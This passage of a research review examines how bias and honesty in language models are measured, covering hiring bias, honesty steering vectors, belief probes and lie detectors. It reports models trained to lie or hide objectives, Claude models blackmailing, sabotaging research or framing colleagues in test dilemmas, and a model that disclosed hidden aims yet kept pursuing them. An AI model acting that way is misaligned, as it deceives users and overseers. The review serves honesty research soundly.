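An edit that equalises interview decisions would need a separate test on pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that several older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet recommended paying them less. Keita and colleagues found that all five of their models gave higher average salary estimates for the male version, by between 1 and 2.8 per cent. Part of this gap came from descriptions such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When those descriptions were held the same, the male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

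### Differences that don't reach the verdict

Testing whether a model uses race is harder than testing whether it treats names equally, because race could change how the model represents an applicant's ability without changing the final yes or no. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They computed an "expertise" direction from contrasting sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding this direction made answers to questions about work more complex. In a hiring task, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-2-2B accepted from 50 to 75 per cent.

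The researchers then asked questions about 20 occupations and added a remark about the user's race, gender or income. The expertise score varied more between groups than the reading level of the answers did. Reading level varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Mentioning a relevant occupation generally reduced the differences.

But reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour. Two answers can be equally hard to read even if one is more encouraging or leaves out a useful step. So the internal differences may have affected the answers in ways the researchers didn't measure.

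The hiring results are weaker evidence of hidden bias. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that internal signals differed between groups even though hiring rates didn't, but their detailed results show no significant differences in expertise scores either. For Gemma-2-2B, the average scores for Black and White men and women all lie between 34.9 and 35.1. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so it is doubtful that the direction measures expertise there.

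Their method could still be a useful check on the edit by Karvonen and Marks. If changing Todd to Tamika still shifts the expertise score after the edit, the name is affecting the assessment by a route the edit missed. Such routes may exist, because a linear edit can leave behind information about a concept that later nonlinear layers can use. There is suggestive evidence that the edited models make no use of race when the clues are names or these four colleges, but no evidence for other clues, such as dialect, address or church membership.

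### Equal treatment and unequal outcomes

A model that made no use of gender could still select women for interview at a much lower rate than men. Suppose it selects only applicants with five unbroken years of experience, and 70 per cent of the men who apply have this but only 50 per cent of the women. Swapping male and female names on the applications would not change its decisions, yet women would get interviews at about 71 per cent of the men's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign of discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The employer can then defend the requirement by showing that the job needs it.

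Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, build this legal distinction into a causal model. They separate the effect of race or gender that runs through education and experience from the effect that runs through names and addresses. If a group lost 4 points through one path and gained 4 through the other, the overall gap would be zero. To estimate both effects, they generated 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so that qualifications differ between groups roughly as they do in the population. They acknowledge that the variables could be sorted differently. A degree from Howard or a women's college would be hard to assign to either path.

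Karvonen and Marks's résumés were identical apart from the clues, so their tests could detect only the effect of those clues. Under the four-fifths rule, unedited Mistral would have raised a warning in the Meta test, since it selected White applicants for interviews at 75 per cent of the rate for Black ones. The edit removed that disparity. Its effect on interview rates in a real pool of applicants, whose qualifications differ, is unknown.

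If the requirement of five unbroken years is unfair, making the model treat men's and women's names alike won't help the women who took time off. Removing a gender direction computed from real biographies might also make career breaks harder for the model to detect, and so raise the women's rate. The company would then have relaxed its requirement for some applicants without deciding to.

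## What it takes to show that a model has been made honest

Researchers can test whether a model treats men's and women's names alike by comparing its verdicts. Honesty is harder to test because it depends on whether what a speaker asserts matches what the speaker believes. If an edit makes a model write fewer false sentences, it may have changed the model's beliefs, its willingness to state them, or only its willingness to answer. Researchers have measured all three and called each one honesty.

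### Honest, accurate, confident and candid

Suppose a coding assistant runs 40 tests of a program and the user asks how they went. Three of the tests failed.

| What the log showed the model | What the model writes | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | "All 40 passed." | No | No |
| No failures, because the log was faulty | "All 40 passed." | No | Yes |
| 3 failures | "37 tests passed." | Yes | Disputed |
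| 3 failures | "I think they all passed, but I'm not certain." | No | No |
| 3 failures | "I'm always open with you. All 40 passed." | No | No |

Honesty and accuracy differ in the case of the faulty log. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that many tests presented as measures of honesty actually measured accuracy. When it measured the two separately, it found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

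"37 tests passed" is true but omits what the user needs to know. A lie detector would miss this omission because, as Anthropic points out, lie detectors score only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Whether the omission is dishonest depends on the definition. *Alignment for Honesty* requires a model to be faithful to what it knows and to express it candidly, but acknowledges a long debate about what honesty means for AI. The last two answers show that a model can sound less confident, or talk about its own openness, without becoming more honest.

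A direction found by contrasting honest with dishonest instructions can capture any mixture of the differences in how the model responds to them. A model told to be honest may state what it believes, but it may also give more detail, hedge more and say that it is being frank. The direction may also include the difference between obeying a request for the truth and obeying a request for a lie.

### What it takes to have a belief

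In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating a representation inside a language model as a belief. The representation should be accurate, meaning that it is usually right about subjects the model knows. It should be coherent, so if it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark the denial as false. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for medicine. Finally, the model has to use it, meaning that the model's behavior depends on it.

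We can apply these conditions to *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. Accuracy was good on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the probes ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 80 to 97 per cent of the time. There was also some evidence of use, since steering along the direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in one model. Uniformity was poor, as probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, where guessing would score 0.5. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91, which could mean that the probe had found a common variable or had combined several narrower ones.

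Probes for lies have a similar problem. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes in its tests gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate honest answers as more dishonest than dishonest ones.

Even a good belief probe wouldn't settle whether a particular false statement was a lie. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that this ambiguity makes many earlier results hard to interpret. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then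 built 13 models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs.

The difference between honesty and accuracy matters when judging edits. If a model believes that the sky is green, it should still say so after a perfect honesty edit. A researcher who scored the edit by how often the model said "blue" would count it as a failure.

MASK treats a model's answer under neutral questioning as its belief, which avoids the need to look inside the model. This is a sensible working rule, but it assumes that pressure changes only what the model asserts, not what it believes. A prompt that casts the model as a company's spokesman and supplies flattering sales figures might also lead it to believe them.

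### The first honesty vectors

The phrase "honesty vector" comes largely from Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 told models to act as honest or dishonest people and found a direction that separated the resulting activations. They could then measure the activations' component along this direction while a model wrote, or add the direction to the activations to change what it wrote.

*The Road To Honest AI* describes an example in which a model reports its real grade, D−. The model was mostly honest, but the vector gave a slight signal of dishonesty at the grade itself. The model had assigned a probability of 39.8 per cent to D and 37.3 per cent to C, and the researchers concluded that it had considered lying. But those probabilities would also fit a model that was unsure which grade it had received. One could check by having the model choose between two equally good names for a cat. If the signal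 appeared there too, it would be tracking indecision.

Li and colleagues, also in 2023, used data from TruthfulQA itself for inference-time intervention, the method Wang and Veitch later tried at randomly chosen attention heads. In the original study, the method raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. That share measures accuracy, and it is evidence about honesty only for questions where the model already had the right answer but gave the wrong one.

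Later work often kept the word "honesty" and the same kind of data. *Representation Tuning* (2024) built honesty vectors from true and false answers to factual questions and trained them into a model's weights. The model tuned for honesty got better at telling common misconceptions from facts, and the one tuned for dishonesty endorsed the misconceptions more than a model trained directly to lie. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) derives a "dishonesty direction" from models fine-tuned on wrong answers and measures how many more wrong answers it causes. But a model trained on wrong answers may believe them, as in the green sky example.

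### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published in November 2025, compares methods on 32 models that showed different forms of dishonesty. A research newsletter, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, gives the main results. The models were honest 27 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised this to 52 per cent, although the training data had nothing to do with the test scenarios. The best method, adding certain prompts, raised it to 65 per cent. Honesty steering vectors did worse than these simpler methods. According to the newsletter, none of the methods looked like a real success.

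Honesty fine-tuning remains a standard comparison. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested nine fine-tuned versions of a model on a detection score where chance is 0.5. An honesty prompt raised the best average from 0.864 to 0.884, very slightly below the score of the paper's own method.

Models trained to lie may differ from models that pick up dishonesty in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they appear to have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions, compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention, and compared methods for getting truthful answers. Three worked most reliably: showing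 the model examples of truthful answers, fine-tuning it on general honesty data, and having it continue plain text without the usual markers of a conversation. None of them stopped the false answers completely.

The "honesty score" in this study rates accuracy and completeness, so it favours methods that make a model write more. One of the methods, having the model continue plain text, produced notably long answers. For one of the models, the prompt also ended by introducing an unbiased AI, and the model then wrote that AI's lines. A model can write lines for a candid character without being candid itself, though having it do so is a useful way to get at the facts.

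### One direction in four settings

The best evidence for honesty steering so far comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Each scenario lists what the model has to disclose, so leaving any of that out counts as dishonest.

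This contrast is careful, but the direction it produces includes candour as well as honesty. Because the researchers averaged activations over whole answers, the direction could also include anything else that distinguishes confessions from deflections, such as an apologetic tone.

The researchers compared three edits. One adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. The "target" edit moves each of these tokens to a fixed value, and the "mirror" edit moves a token further the more dishonest it looks. For example, if the boundary is 2, the target is 6 and a token has a component of 1.9, the target edit moves the token by 4.1. The mirror edit, at the strength of 4 that the researchers chose for Llama-3.3-70B, moves it by 2 × 4 × (2 − 1.9) = 0.8.

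The difference mattered because in Llama the activations for ordinary answers lie near the boundary or on its dishonest side. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the researchers' own summary, reports that a judge comparing answers to ordinary requests preferred the target-edited model's to the unedited model's only about 9 per cent of the time. For the mirror edit the figure was about 42 per cent, where 50 would mean no loss. An ordinary answer such as a soup recipe isn't dishonest, so the component can't be a general measure of honesty in this model, though it does separate confessions from deflections when the model is giving one or the other.

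Herbster and colleagues then applied the direction in settings unlike the ones it came from:

| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to win | Games won by the impostors' opponents | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama fine-tuned on risky financial advice | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

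In the fourth setting, AuditBench, an investigator tries to uncover a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The investigator succeeded 83 to 91 per cent of the time with the new vector and 42 to 44 per cent of the time without steering.

On MASK, the target edit cut the dishonesty rate from 46.4 to 18.8 per cent, a reduction of about 60 per cent. Steering in Anthropic's evaluation had achieved a 15 per cent reduction. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better contrasting data and a search for the best layer.

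MASK's score measures how rarely a model lies, so evasive answers count in the model's favour. Suppose that 46 of a model's 100 answers are lies, 34 are honest and 20 are evasive, and that steering reduces the lies to 19. The model would give 61 honest answers if the other 27 lies all became honest, but still only 34 if they all became evasive. The first outcome is more likely because the steering direction came from scenarios that penalise evasion, but confirming it would require separate counts of honest and evasive answers.

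The *Among Us* result is impressive, but lying is part of the game, as bluffing is part of poker, so an honest player can do it. A vector that stops impostors from lying seems to promote disclosure even where nobody is owed it. The 95 per cent figure may also partly reflect worse play, because the target edit does so much damage to ordinary answers. The 80 per cent figure for the mirror edit is safer evidence.

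The fine-tuned model gives the clearest evidence that the vector isn't simply a direction for good behaviour, since a model can be open about having bad aims. Training on risky financial advice had made 40.7 per cent of its answers misaligned. Steering raised its honesty score above the original model's 56.3 per cent, but 24.2 per cent of its answers were still misaligned under the target edit and 20.8 per cent under the mirror edit.

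What the vector represents matters much less for AuditBench, because if steering leads a model to reveal a hidden behaviour, the investigator can look for that behaviour with the vector switched off.

A more basic control is to ask about things that honesty shouldn't affect. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) checks whether an honesty edit also changes a model's arbitrary preferences, such as favourite colours and foods, and counts such changes as errors. Prompting did badly on this check. In one version of OLMo3, prompting shifted 15.2 per cent of the answers it was meant to shift and 34.9 per cent of those about arbitrary preferences.

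### When the label decides the reading

In 2025, Berg and colleagues suppressed sparse autoencoder features labeled as related to deception and role-play, and the model claimed more often to have conscious experience. It made this claim less often when they amplified the same features.

If the labels are right, one natural reading is that the model believes it has experiences and usually hides the fact. But the features might instead represent something like contradicting the user or stepping outside a role, and suppressing them might make the model more likely to say yes. Both readings fit the measured change, so the labels are the only reason to prefer the first.

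Joshi and colleagues explain that a feature's label is weak support because researchers usually test whether it predicts when the feature is active on new text, which doesn't confirm how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Labels can score well on this test even when they describe random structure. Berg and colleagues had some further evidence, since suppressing the features also made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful, but as with the truthfulness vectors, that is a gain in accuracy rather than honesty. A better test would be whether suppressing the features also makes the model claim to have eaten breakfast. If it did, the suppression would be making the model more likely to agree with whatever it is asked, rather than more willing to confess.

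Even an accurate deception label would support only a claim about belief. A model that sincerely reported having experiences could still be wrong.

### Can a local edit create a disposition?

People who call a model honest usually mean that it will tell the truth even in situations nobody has tried. A model with an honesty vector permanently switched on could have this disposition, even though the vector only adds a few thousand numbers at one layer. A drug can act on one kind of receptor and leave a patient calm in traffic, at work and in arguments with relatives, and we would still call the patient calm even though the change was local.

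This seems right, given the range of settings in which a single direction worked. The direction came from the original Llama and still worked after others had fine-tuned the model. However, the disposition would belong to the model together with the vector, and would disappear if someone removed the vector. The comparison with drugs also suggests how a model could seem honest without being so. A heavily sedated patient looks calm but wouldn't get out of a burning building, and a model could likewise avoid lying only because it declines every awkward question.

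It is still uncertain how widely the disposition holds. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that such vectors survive realistic further training, and gives even odds that the same direction would work on forms of misalignment it didn't test.

### What carries over from training

Training changes the weights, so its effects last without an edit at every token, but they can still be narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing colleagues for crimes in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its ethics and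 values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training had included dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Lindsey's December 2026 update nevertheless warns that alignment training often generalises poorly.

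These tests cover dishonesty along with other kinds of misconduct. They still matter for interpreting an honesty result, because success on cases like the training data was poor evidence about other cases. Good demonstrations also don't determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

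Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. It complicates any test of honesty, because if honesty means that assertions match beliefs, someone has to decide which answer reflects the model's belief.

Training can also make a model more candid without making it behave better. *Spilling the Beans*, described in the November 2025 newsletter, trained a model on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned, the model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its hidden objectives, depending on the task, but it kept pursuing them. A model without this training revealed none of the details.

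Conversely, after further training, a coding agent might take fewer improper actions but more often fail to mention that a missing file blocked its work. A single alignment score could rise in both cases without showing whether the model had become more candid.

### Tests that would tell the components apart

A researcher who thinks an edit has increased honesty can test the rival explanations one at a time.

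| Rival explanation | Test | What an honest model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Train a falsehood into the model, check that it relies on it, then ask about it | Continue to assert the falsehood |
| Caution | Count refusals and evasions separately from true statements | Say what it believes |
| Lower confidence | Mix questions it can answer with questions it can't | Hedge only on the second kind |
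| Candour alone | Ask for a plain falsehood under pressure, and separately withhold any question about a relevant fact | Refuse the falsehood, and mention the fact if honesty includes candour |
| Talk about honesty | Delete declarations of openness before scoring | Score as well as before |
| Obedience | Give it a motive to lie but no instruction to | Tell the truth |
| A general change in answers | Ask about favourite colours and foods | Answer as it did before the edit |
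| Inability to pretend | Have it play poker or write a villain's lines | Bluff, and let the villain lie |

The accuracy test is the most revealing, because a model scores better on almost every other measure by getting the facts right. It is also difficult, because it requires evidence that the model actually holds the false belief. Cooney and colleagues' checks on written reasoning provide some of this evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions suggest other sources. For example, a model that believed the sky was green should choose green paint for a picture of it without being prompted about the sky's colour.

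If the edit is a round of training, it needs its own control. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* proposes training one copy of a model on false conclusions and another on true ones, with the same task and with reasoning that the model wrote itself. Any change that appears in both copies comes from the task, so only a difference between them can come from the falsehood.

Running all these tests on thousands of answers would require an automatic lie detector. In some of the tests that Anthropic describes, detectors fine-tuned for this purpose barely beat models that had only been prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned ones. A detector might also miss many of the lies that remain after an edit, if most of them are of an unfamiliar kind. To catch those, people would still have to read the answers and find out what the model believed.
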